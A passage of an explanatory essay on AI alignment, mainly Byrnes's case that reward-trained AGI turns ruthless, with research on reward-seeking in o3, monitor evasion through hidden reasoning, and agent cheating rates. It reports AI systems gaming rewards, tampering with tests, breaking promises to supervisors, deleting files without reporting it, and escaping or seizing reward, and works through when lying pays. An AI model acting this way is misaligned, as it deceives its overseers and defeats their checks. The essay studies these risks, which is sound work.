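With a learning rate (α) of 0.1, the estimate for the winning plan rises from 8.8 to 8.92, so the AGI becomes a little more likely to choose it again. In longer tasks, the critic also learns to value situations that usually lead to reward, so it can rate a step highly even when the reward is months away.

The world model may accurately predict how the customer would feel about this, but those feelings affect the critic's evaluation only if they affect profit or complaints. Greater intelligence wouldn't fix this, since the AGI would use its more accurate world model to find more effective ways to hide the form.

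### Two ways to do something impressive

Byrnes makes the general case in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. Suppose an AI can found a company and run it for years, or invent a new field of science. Random actions would essentially never achieve that, and Byrnes says that in practice the AI could find actions that work in only two ways. It could imitate people, by predicting what a skilled person would do in its situation and doing it. Or it could have desires about how the future turns out and search for actions that fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism. Reinforcement learning and model-based planning both work in the second way, and a brain-like AGI would use them together.

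An AI that imitates people will mostly not be ruthless, because most people aren't. A search for whatever best achieves an objective, by any means available, has no such source of decency. Byrnes argues that such a search turns "it's good if the human is happy" into maximising the probability that the human is happy, for example by forcibly drugging them. He adds that anyone who worked with reinforcement learning or planning algorithms in the 2010s will confirm that these algorithms behave this way unless programmers go out of their way to prevent it. He has no objection to ruthlessness in a program that plays chess or designs chips.

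Byrnes argues that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. He credits human progress to the reinforcement learning and planning in people's brains. He expects an enormous market for AI that could make similar progress, so he thinks somebody will eventually build it unless others stop them by force.

Byrnes applies this conclusion to language models too. He argues that if they keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never become superintelligent and some other kind of system will, and that if somebody does make them superintelligent, it will be by giving them the full power of consequentialism. He says it hardly matters which happens, because he expects ruthlessness in both cases unless somebody invents a technique to prevent it.

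If this argument is right, the off-ramp claim affects when dangerous AI arrives and who builds it, but has little effect on how dangerous it is. The argument goes well beyond what most worried researchers believe. Byrnes describes a larger group, whose estimates of human extinction from AI range from about 5% to 50%, who think ruthless superintelligence might come from a race between companies or from careless or malicious programmers. He thinks competent, well-meaning programmers would also build ruthless superintelligence if they used current methods.

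### When the objective or the critic is wrong

The kettle seller's programmers cared about customers but penalised complaints. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) collects real cases of this kind. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. In a third, people watched a simulated hand through a camera and rated whether it had grasped a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

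Byrnes's favourite example is a program that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. All these systems were weak, and their researchers could see the result and fix the reward. The hand is the most worrying case because its behaviour fooled its human raters.

Worries like these became less common after ChatGPT, but Byrnes thinks they will return because a brain-like AGI will get its desires from a reward function written in Python or something similar. He doubts that developers could solve the problem by training a second network to recognise good and bad behaviour and using its output as the reward, as chatbot developers do. Pretraining has already made a chatbot capable, so developers can train it lightly on this reward, but a brain-like AGI would have to learn all its behaviour from the reward. Light training would leave it incompetent, and training it hard enough to make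 it capable would teach it to exploit the second network's mistakes.

A chatbot that exploits its reward model's flaws only produces nonsense. Byrnes expects a more powerful learner to exploit such flaws competently, because human brains can carry out elaborate new plans, such as a moon landing or a palace coup, successfully on the first try. Today's reinforcement learning mostly can't do this, so past examples show that systems exploit loopholes but are poor evidence of how much harm a capable system would do by exploiting one.

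An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward function is right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward had always been for the coin, but during training, going for the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In a brain-like AGI, it would happen because the planner relies on the critic, which only approximates the reward function and is learned from past experience.

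Byrnes thinks researchers who work on language models overstate this problem because they usually picture a system that stops learning once it is in use. A brain-like AGI would keep learning, so its critic would correct its estimate after a few runs without a coin. He makes two exceptions. One is a plan that can't be undone, such as copying itself out of the laboratory or rewriting its own reward function, because the correction would come too late. The other is anything the agent deliberately avoids trying, as people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. The critic then never gets the experience that would change its estimate.

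Continual learning causes a further problem, because an AGI that invents new ideas changes as it uses them. Suppose an AGI that runs a hospital will only treat patients who agree to treatment. Over several months, it learns enough about persuasion to word a question so that almost anybody says yes. It still seeks agreement, but agreement now means much less than it did when the programmers tested the system. Byrnes thinks an AGI that has good intentions when it is tested becomes a different AGI as it runs.

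Continual learning also makes supervision harder. One popular proposal is to have a weaker, trusted AI check a sample of a stronger one's decisions. Byrnes imagines an AGI that has spent six months planning a new company. All its decisions rest on what it has learned in that time, so a supervisor who checks one in 1,000 would need to learn nearly as much as one who checks them all. If the trusted AI learns that much, its own values may shift too.

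### Why punishing lies might teach concealment

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an outside observer could see, such as an AI's actions or the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in use are behaviorist, including the ones for chatbots. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that they will all eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. Programmers can punish only the lies they detect, so the reward always favours not getting caught lying but favours not lying only when somebody is checking.

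To see when this matters, suppose an honest answer earns 1 point, an undetected lie earns 1.5, and a lie that the supervisor catches costs 10. If the supervisor catches lies with probability *p*, the average return from lying is

1.5 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* = 1.5 − 11.5 × *p*

Suppose an AI gets 1 point for honesty, 1.5 for an undetected lie and −10 for a detected one. Lying then earns more on average than honesty when the chance of being caught is below about 4.3%. An AI that can't tell safe lies from risky ones, and faces an average chance of 20%, averages −0.8 for lying and learns to be honest. An AI that can identify the cases where the chance is 1% averages about 1.4 by lying in those cases and gets 1 for honesty in the rest. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers the threshold to about 0.5%, but makes no difference where the AI is sure that it won't be caught.

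Developers can stage fake opportunities to misbehave and punish any AI that takes them. Byrnes supports such traps as a check on an AI but denies that they would make one trustworthy. He compares the AI to a prisoner who has been caught and harshly punished several times for trying to escape. The prisoner still wants to leave, and if a riot leaves the front door open and a bus is waiting outside, he will get on it. Byrnes also argues that an AI that falls for a trap would get better at recognising traps, just as someone who likes scones and buys a bad one concludes only that this scone was bad, and gets better at spotting bad scones.

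Wanting to get away with lies is far from wanting to take over the world, but Byrnes links the two by arguing that almost any aim is easier to achieve with a "friend on the outside". An AI that wants to win video games could secretly copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could earn money and buy more computing power. If the AI wanted to write good scientific papers, the copy could hire people and run experiments. Byrnes admits that this step isn't airtight, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the most effective strategy, especially in settings as complicated as the real world.

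A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay thought that breaking rules would often be a worse strategy than following them, because chances to cheat safely would be rare and the punishment severe. The commenter added that people are good at reading one another, so anybody who only pretended to care about their friends would end up with fewer close ones. The first argument holds as long as the AI often misjudges its chances to cheat safely. Byrnes replied that keeping two stories straight is easy, since people can discuss the plot of a television programme and then the actors' lives without getting confused. He thinks lying is tiring for emotional reasons that an AI wouldn't share. A capable AI could also consider what its supervisors would look for. Neither has measured how often a trained AI would judge its chances correctly.

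Another objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", so training might settle on the simpler version. Byrnes replies that reinforcement learning can learn exceptions, since MuZero can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. Better monitoring would reduce the number of successful lies, and he grants that AI assistants might stop a system of similar ability from getting far. But the assistants would still miss some lies, and they could have the same hidden motives.

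The claim about what the reward teaches is stronger than the claim about how far the AI will generalize from it. In an earlier version of the essay, Byrnes gave more weight to the idea that an AI could progress smoothly from flattery to manipulation to mind control. He played this down after a commenter's criticism and now concedes that capable assistants might prevent that progression.

### Would an agent seize its own reward?

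An agent that cares about reward might skip its task and take control of whatever delivers the reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make this argument in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. They imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 rating the state of the world. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience is equally consistent with the reward being the number on the box or the number the camera sees.

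An agent that is unsure whether its reward depends on what the camera sees or on what its designers intended has a reason to run an experiment, such as holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the camera explanation is right, and the agent can have the highest possible reward for as long as nobody removes the paper. It can never be completely certain that nobody will, so it always gains a little by using more energy and resources to protect the camera, and people need those resources too. This conclusion assumes, among other things, that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, loses little by running the experiment and has no strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended. Cohen and his colleagues acknowledge that nearly all their assumptions are open to dispute.

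Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and that an agent need not end up valuing reward itself. Suppose an AI earns reward for putting away rubbish in a room with blue walls. It may come to want tidy rooms, and Turner sees no more reason to expect it to think about reward than about blue walls.

The two sides disagree partly because they are describing different machines. Cohen and his colleagues analyse an agent that is assumed to plan to maximise reward, whereas Turner describes what training does to a neural network. A brain-like AGI would fall between the two, because it would plan towards its critic's estimates, and training would shape those estimates to match reward. If its critic gave tampering a low value, the AGI could understand that tampering would produce a lot of reward and still refuse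 to try it, like the person who avoids the drug. Turner's tidy robot is therefore possible on Byrnes's account, provided it never experiments with its own reward.

Turner's argument weakens Byrnes's case less than it weakens Cohen's. Byrnes expects an AI trained to write scientific papers to come to want to impress its graders, but his argument about the friend on the outside also applies if the AI sincerely wants to write good papers. Turner's robot would have a motive to acquire resources if it cared enough about tidy rooms and could plan far enough ahead.

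Whether an agent comes to think about reward may also depend on how varied its training is. A habit of putting away rubbish helps in one kind of task, but working out what earns reward helps in all of them. *Physics of RL* studies this with a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if training includes enough different tasks, even when it starts out very unlikely. This suggests that Turner's argument is stronger for narrow systems than for the general ones people worry about, though a toy model can't show how varied training would have to be for reward-seeking to dominate in real systems. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that the reasons for expecting reward-seekers apply equally to agents with several related motives, so an AI that doesn't want reward itself could want something similar.

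### Are there really only two explanations?

Several commenters on the 2026 essay asked how Byrnes knew there were only two ways to do impressive things. He conceded that conventional programming is a third, but doubted that it could produce superintelligence. If another approach plausibly could, he said, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a reasonable guess about current research, but a weak reason to be confident about superintelligence, which Byrnes himself thinks will probably depend on something nobody has invented.

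Commenters also proposed mixed ways of learning. One commenter argued that people often change their minds because something surprised them, which is neither copying other people nor pursuing a goal in any dangerous sense. People also set goals based on values they already have, and notice when achieving a goal has led them away from those values. An AI might learn in the same way if its developers kept training its character alongside its abilities. Byrnes answered, as he had about the sealed box, that selecting ideas by whether they work would eventually overwhelm whatever character the AI began with. The commenter thought Byrnes was quite possibly wrong, because developers could make sure that character training always kept some influence.

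An AI could get all its abilities from searching for actions that lead to the consequences it wants, and still not be ruthless if it also valued honesty and other people's welfare. Byrnes agrees, and his research depends on this being possible. But he claims that nobody knows how to make an AI value those things. The commenters' proposal is one possible method, but nobody has tried it on a system that learns indefinitely.

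Byrnes has said which results would count against his view. He would "definitely" be confused if a company trained a model entirely by RL from verifiable rewards, starting from random weights, and the model wasn't psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model still behaved decently after so much of this training that its written reasoning was no longer recognisable in any language. He didn't promise to change his mind in either case, but these are clearer tests than most people in the debate offer.

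### The human exception

People learn from reward and make plans, and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes gives the example of Alice, a retired hospice nurse alone in a remote house with her dying daughter during a blizzard. Nobody will ever know how Alice treats her daughter. He predicts that more than 90% of people in Alice's place would try to make the daughter feel comfortable and loved. Reward-based learning can therefore produce kindness that doesn't depend on the fear of getting caught.

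In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes argues that all human desires, including compassion and the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from the brain's reward function. Evolution shaped that function to include innate social drives, so most people care about their friends and feel bad about breaking norms. Programmers could give an AGI any reward function they liked, but nobody knows which one would stop it from being indifferent to whether people live or die. Byrnes has made the same criticism of designs by LeCun and by the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton.

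Human social drives also seem to be a kind of reward that programmers rarely write. Byrnes believes they respond to what a person is thinking as well as what they do. The brain's reward circuits can't interpret a thought directly, so he proposes that the critic and similar learned predictors summarise each thought for them. In his theory, such a circuit can make a plan to betray a friend unpleasant as soon as the person thinks of it, even if nobody would find out. A reward based only on behaviour can respond only after the betrayal happens and somebody notices.

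He guesses that the genome's instructions for compassion and norm-following are equivalent to between a few dozen and a few hundred lines of readable Python. He is trying to work out roughly what those instructions are and adapt them for an AGI. He spent years on the neuroscience, and by early 2026 had turned to relating what he had learned to reward functions for AI. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* adopts his division of the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that steers it, and agrees that some of the most useful insights for alignment will come from studying how one part teaches the other.

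One commenter suspected that all this was unnecessary. In the commenter's view, most people ended up sincere because human groups favoured good allies and people learned to detect false friends. Developers could put AI under the same pressure, and could also inspect its internal workings and run it through the same situation many times. Byrnes replied that evolution shaped the reward function itself over many generations, whereas AI developers normally write the reward function once and train the AI on it. He also argued that a ruthless person who wanted as many grandchildren as possible could copy anything a loving person did, whenever that served the goal.

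The commenter has a point that if pretending always worked as well as sincerity, it would be odd that so few people are sociopaths. Byrnes thinks evolution had no way to build a direct desire for grandchildren into the brain, and that people wouldn't plan well enough to make good use of one, though an AGI might. People also evolved among others of roughly equal intelligence, so their friends had a fair chance of seeing through a pretence. Human judges might not have that chance with a much cleverer AGI. The proposal looks more promising for early systems than for later ones.

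Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists but that researchers are nowhere near having it. He doesn't treat the human example as proof that one exists, because a child may become kind only by growing up in a human body, in a human community and at human speed, which nobody could practically arrange for an AI.

### Where Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky

Byrnes expects disaster by default, but he thinks alignment is easier than Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky often compares AI training with evolution, which selected people for having descendants, yet many people use contraception. Evolution shaped innate drives, and those drives then shaped each person's desires during life. Byrnes expects AGI programmers to write the drives themselves, which removes one of the two steps at which things could go wrong.

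Byrnes also thinks a superintelligence could care about how things happen as well as how they end. If it only wants its user to hold power in the distant future, its best plan might be to lock the user up somewhere safe, take over the world and hand over control later. But if it wants the user to keep power throughout, it has to leave the user free to correct it or switch it off. Byrnes believes that Yudkowsky and others expect preferences about how things happen to give way to preferences about final outcomes, and that nobody has made a compelling argument for this.

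A commenter replying to Byrnes argued that an AI's preferences about its own actions may not carry over to its successors. An AI that dislikes committing murder may have no objection to building a successor that commits it, whereas one that wants more people to be alive will build a successor that wants the same. Byrnes suggested that a preference for the user to keep power throughout avoids the problem, because it is about the state of the world and not about who does what. He also suggested that a sense of responsibility might carry over, since someone who builds a robot to kill a friend is still a bad friend, but he wasn't sure that this argument would survive close philosophical examination.

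If preferences like these can last, developers have more alignment targets to choose from. The AI's own idea of a good future wouldn't have to be exactly right, because the AI could help people reflect for a long time and then accept what they decided.

None of this makes Byrnes hopeful. When the podcaster Liron Shapira pressed him for his probability of catastrophe in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* (2026), he reluctantly gave 90%, with caveats about what the number meant. He compared the situation to a film in which the hero is trapped, but without screenwriters who can be trusted to think of an escape. He said that his difficulty in imagining a good outcome was partly a fact about himself. Separately, according to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he agreed with about 90% of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

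An estimate that high requires high confidence at every step. Suppose catastrophe required three independent steps: somebody builds superintelligence, it turns out ruthless, and nobody prevents or contains it in time. Each step would need a probability of about 97% to give 90% overall. At 80% each, the total would be 51%. Byrnes can reply that catastrophe has other routes, including a superintelligence that is merely callous, and he expects the dangerous system to arrive with little warning, which makes containment less likely. But the step from consequentialism to ruthlessness depends on how an AI's values develop as it learns for years without human input, and neither the old game-playing agents nor today's language models have learned that way.

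## Does more reinforcement learning make language models resemble the feared successors?

A brain-like AGI would get all its behaviour from reward, whereas early chatbots got nearly all of theirs from human text. Current language models learn from both, and labs keep increasing the share that comes from reward. If training on reward can weaken what a model learned from human text, some of the dangers Byrnes expects from a successor could appear in language models first.

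### Three stages of training

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes sorts a model's behaviour into sincere decency, feigned decency (which lasts only until the model has a chance to do harm) and anything rude or incoherent. He argues that pretraining makes sincere decency far more common than feigned, and that feedback training removes most of the rude or incoherent behaviour without changing the ratio of sincere to feigned, which was 30 to 1 in the invented example given earlier.

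Byrnes argues that RL from verifiable rewards should make feigned decency more common relative to sincere decency, because the program that checks the answer rewards any answer that passes. A coding model that tampers with the tests until they pass earns the same reward as one that fixes the bug, and sincere decency would rule out that kind of shortcut. He bases this partly on his general argument about ruthlessness and partly on complaints from heavy users that the reasoning models of 2025 lied and cheated more than earlier models.

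He suggests thinking of this training as having an exchange rate, at which developers buy competence and pay in feigned decency. To see how much the rate matters, suppose the feigned kind gains on the sincere kind by a fraction *a* in each round of training. After *n* rounds,

feigned ÷ sincere = (1/30) × (1 + *a*)ⁿ

| Gain per round (*a*) | Feigned share after 20 rounds | Feigned share after 50 rounds |
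|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1% | 4% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% | 80% |

The numbers are made up, but they show why two labs could do the same amount of reinforcement learning and get very different models. Labs can lower *a* by fixing tasks that a model can pass by cheating. Such tasks were common in early versions of this training. Byrnes doesn't know whether labs can get *a* to zero.

His diagram may make the older models look better behaved than they were. Bing's Sydney threatened users before labs did much of this kind of training, so some of the bad behaviour that people blame on reinforcement learning may predate it.

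### Working out what the grader wants

Feigned decency is hard to measure because it looks like real decency. Researchers have had more success measuring a related trait, reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would earn reward and acts on that. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes it from reward hacking, another name for specification gaming. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that the boat that circled its targets was hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A coding model that decides not to fake a test result because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward, even though it behaves as intended.

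In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish a model that does what its users want from one that does what its grader wants. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run, which trained only for capabilities, with no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on thousands of invented news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts.

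In one set of documents, OpenAI's automated grader preferred list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the Python programming language), while users preferred ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences were the other way round. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used comprehensions:

gap = rate when the grader likes them and users don't − rate when users like them and the grader doesn't

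A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The researchers needed the preferences to conflict because, in earlier trials, models that learned one party's preference assumed the others shared it. They also had reason not to state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may take such a statement for a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 took it for a test and wrote the code that users wanted.

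To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of OpenAI's openly released model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly indicated whom each copy was trying to please.

In the o3 run, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The corresponding gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional EU law. So the training had not simply made the model more responsive to anyone's wishes.

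The researchers then tried the method on honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

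Learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. When both had learned instead that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version was the more honest of the two. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned would earn reward. This problem is easy to miss, because a developer who tested the late version with a grader that rewarded honesty would have been reassured.

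*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a case in which a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

These were unfinished versions that OpenAI never released, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. In a first attempt to find the effect elsewhere, the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL from verifiable rewards. The effect did not replicate, so reinforcement learning doesn't produce reward-seeking in every model. o3 may have had far more of this training, or something particular to OpenAI's run may have caused the trend.

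### Why varied training might spread it

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase, because working out what the grader rewards helps in many kinds of task. A simplified calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how this could happen. Suppose a model starts with a useful habit for each kind of task, and each habit is 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. A habit doubles in strength every 100 practice attempts at its own kind of task. Reward-seeking doubles only every 200 attempts, but attempts at any kind of task count toward it.

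If the developers spend all 4,000 attempts on one kind of task, the habit doubles 40 times and reward-seeking 20 times, so reward-seeking stays negligible. If they divide the attempts among ten kinds of task, each habit doubles only four times, while reward-seeking still doubles 20 times and ends up about 65 times as common as any of the habits. Reward-seeking overtakes the habits at about four kinds of task, with no extra computing.

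In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to win out, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It provides a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on real training runs. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward.

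This is a problem for developers because varying the tasks is also the usual remedy when a model learns the wrong goal. An agent that has learned to run to the right-hand end of a level, where the coin has always been, will stop doing so if its designers train it with the coin in other places. But a competent reward-seeker also gets full reward on the new tasks, so training on them doesn't correct its reward-seeking.

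All these calculations assume that a model that becomes more reward-seeking in one kind of task also becomes more so in the others. That seems plausible for a model that can reason in general terms about how its developers score it. But only experiments can show how completely the trait carries over in a real system, and the Olmo result is a reason to be careful.

### What penalties and monitors miss

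In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model during training when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The model discussed cheating openly less often, but it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating, so its reasoning alone would have made the improvement look larger than it was. The researchers recommended against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

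Even without such a penalty, written reasoning is an incomplete record. Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts on tests for reward-seeking, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. They also cite Anthropic's monitoring of activity inside its networks, which found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 internally tracked which training tasks it could exploit, and did so increasingly as training went on. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell.

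This weakens the safety case for language models, which relies partly on readable reasoning. However, OpenAI's experiment shows what can happen when developers apply reward to the reasoning itself, not that reinforcement learning always hides a model's motives. Companies can avoid applying reward to the reasoning if they take enough care.

### How much models differ

Not all of the best recent models cheat a lot, so more reinforcement learning does not simply mean more cheating. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario,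 an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

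The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both use a great deal of reinforcement learning. The rates for Google's two models in the table differ by nearly 55 percentage points. Something other than the type of system is causing these differences, and the obvious candidates are developers' choices of training tasks, graders and corrective training. Gray Swan tested the models' behaviour, not their training methods, so we can't tell from its figures which choices mattered.

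OpenAI's earlier record also suggests that rates can change quickly. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, released earlier in 2026, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model on one of METR's standard set-ups. Because METR and Gray Swan used different tests, the contrast with GPT-6.2 Astra is only suggestive.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test and the instructions. Dreadnode, a company that sells AI security tools, ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 37.1% of apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Of two earlier audits of similar exercises, one found cheating in 0.3% of logs and the other in 3.4% of successes. Stern instructions not to cheat cut the models' tendency to do so from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when warned, and much of the remaining cheating shifted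 from web searches to probing the test's own infrastructure.

A model might also have a low cheating rate because it is trying to do the job properly or because it expects somebody to check. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may do well on alignment tests for the second reason. Gray Swan's test is therefore better evidence that the models at the bottom cheat than of why the models at the top don't.

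*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Højmark and colleagues found some experimental support for this when they measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its reward. On list comprehensions, its gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model, although those tasks gave it no opportunity to practise cheating. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

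### What a model was like beforehand

Other groups have found similar differences between models. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put language models through four kinds of training game with built-in loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit them without being told to. By contrast, in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers used a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and had more trouble than they expected getting reinforcement learning to produce cheating. They suspect that the models they used, from the Qwen 3 family, don't readily extend cheating from one problem to others. In separate experiments that trained models on examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss models extended it much more readily.

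One reason could be that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes. The research group Geodesic uses a toy model to study how a model's state before heavy reinforcement learning affects the result, including a tendency for common behaviours to grow faster than rare ones. A developer who makes sincere behaviour more common beforehand would then give it an advantage that training increases. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that this can begin in pretraining, because what the training text says about AI influences whether a model behaves well.

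Imitation can also pass on bad traits, since later training often teaches a model to copy another AI's answers. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two odd traits of Google's Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model whose answers it had copied. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not remove the traits, but replacing the answers with another model's did. Engels and Nanda add that a developer who uses reinforcement learning to give one model a good trait could pass it on to others more easily.

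So a model can inherit the results of reinforcement learning through imitation, without going through that training itself. This complicates Byrnes's argument, which treats imitation as the source of human decency, because the model may be copying an AI that learned to please its grader rather than a person.

### A difference of degree

Earlier, the clearest difference between a chatbot and a planner was that a planner consults its objective every time it acts, while developers use a chatbot's reward model only during training. Reward-seeking makes this difference less clear. The late version of o3 had no grader attached when it broke its promise, but it had learned a representation of one and acted on it. In this respect, it was more like a planner with an objective than a mimic.

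Language models still start from an enormous amount of human writing, and their weights stay fixed while they work, whereas a brain-like AGI would start without human habits and keep learning. Current models also don't yet pursue a goal steadily when they misbehave. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls their misalignment somewhat incoherent, though it increasingly resembles a drive to score well. Redwood thinks it far from certain that such drives will take hold, partly because of inoculation prompting. Developers using this method tell the model during training that exploiting a loophole is allowed, so that exploiting it doesn't teach the model to defy instructions. Højmark and colleagues regard the method as a partial remedy.

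Byrnes treats the difference as one of degree when he discusses language models that might become superintelligent. He argues that they would have to be selected far more for competence and would be influenced far less by internet text. A transformer that had spent years learning by trial and error could still be called a "language model" yet have most of the problems of a brain-like AGI.

For safety, the kind of system a lab says it has built therefore matters less than how much of the system's ability came from reward and what that reward left out. The amount of computing used for reinforcement learning is a poor measure of reward's contribution, because most of it goes into generating attempts. Comparing versions of one model from different points in training, as Højmark and colleagues did, is more informative. They recommend that labs look for reward-seeking during training and not only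 after release.

A difference of degree can still produce an abrupt change. In the first table, with a 10% gain per round, feigned decency rises from 18% of the total at round 20 to 80% at round 50. In the example with 4,000 attempts, a habit is about ten times as common as reward-seeking when there are three kinds of task, but reward-seeking is about four times as common as the habit when there are five. A lab could cause such a change just by adding more tasks of the kind it already uses.

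## Would a new kind of AI arrive with less warning?

Developers have been able to correct language models' faults from one release to the next. A new kind of AI might become dangerous too quickly for that. The amount of warning depends on how long the AI is visibly useful before it becomes dangerous, and has little to do with when it arrives. If language models became AGI in 2032, the public would have watched them improve for ten years. If a different kind of AI became AGI in 2045, six months after most researchers first took it seriously, people would have much less warning even though it arrived 13 years later.

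Researchers call the transition from AI of modest importance to superintelligence "takeoff". According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Byrnes expects takeoff to last zero to two years, and Christiano, the best-known advocate of "slow" takeoff, expects a few years. Both mostly expect a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition, and they disagree mainly about what the world will look like just before it.

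### Byrnes's argument for a sudden takeoff

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that a fairly simple general method of learning exists and that nobody has found it yet. He considers the cortex the main source of human intelligence, and it seems to use much the same learning method throughout. The instructions for the whole brain fit into the genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection with life on the African savannah.

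He also guesses that it would need very little computing. An AGI that thinks at human speed would run on something like one consumer gaming graphics card, and developers could even train it on one. He puts the training at 1,000 times less computing than language models needed in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so that comes to 2 × 10²². Ten H100 chips, at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would finish in

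2 × 10²² ÷ (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days

This is close to his own guess of a couple of weeks. The figure of 2 × 10²² is much less certain because it depends on his opinions about what the brain computes. The commenter who estimated the computing in a human lifetime got a figure 15 times as large, and the forum sceptic's figure for the brain implies one 50,000 times as large.

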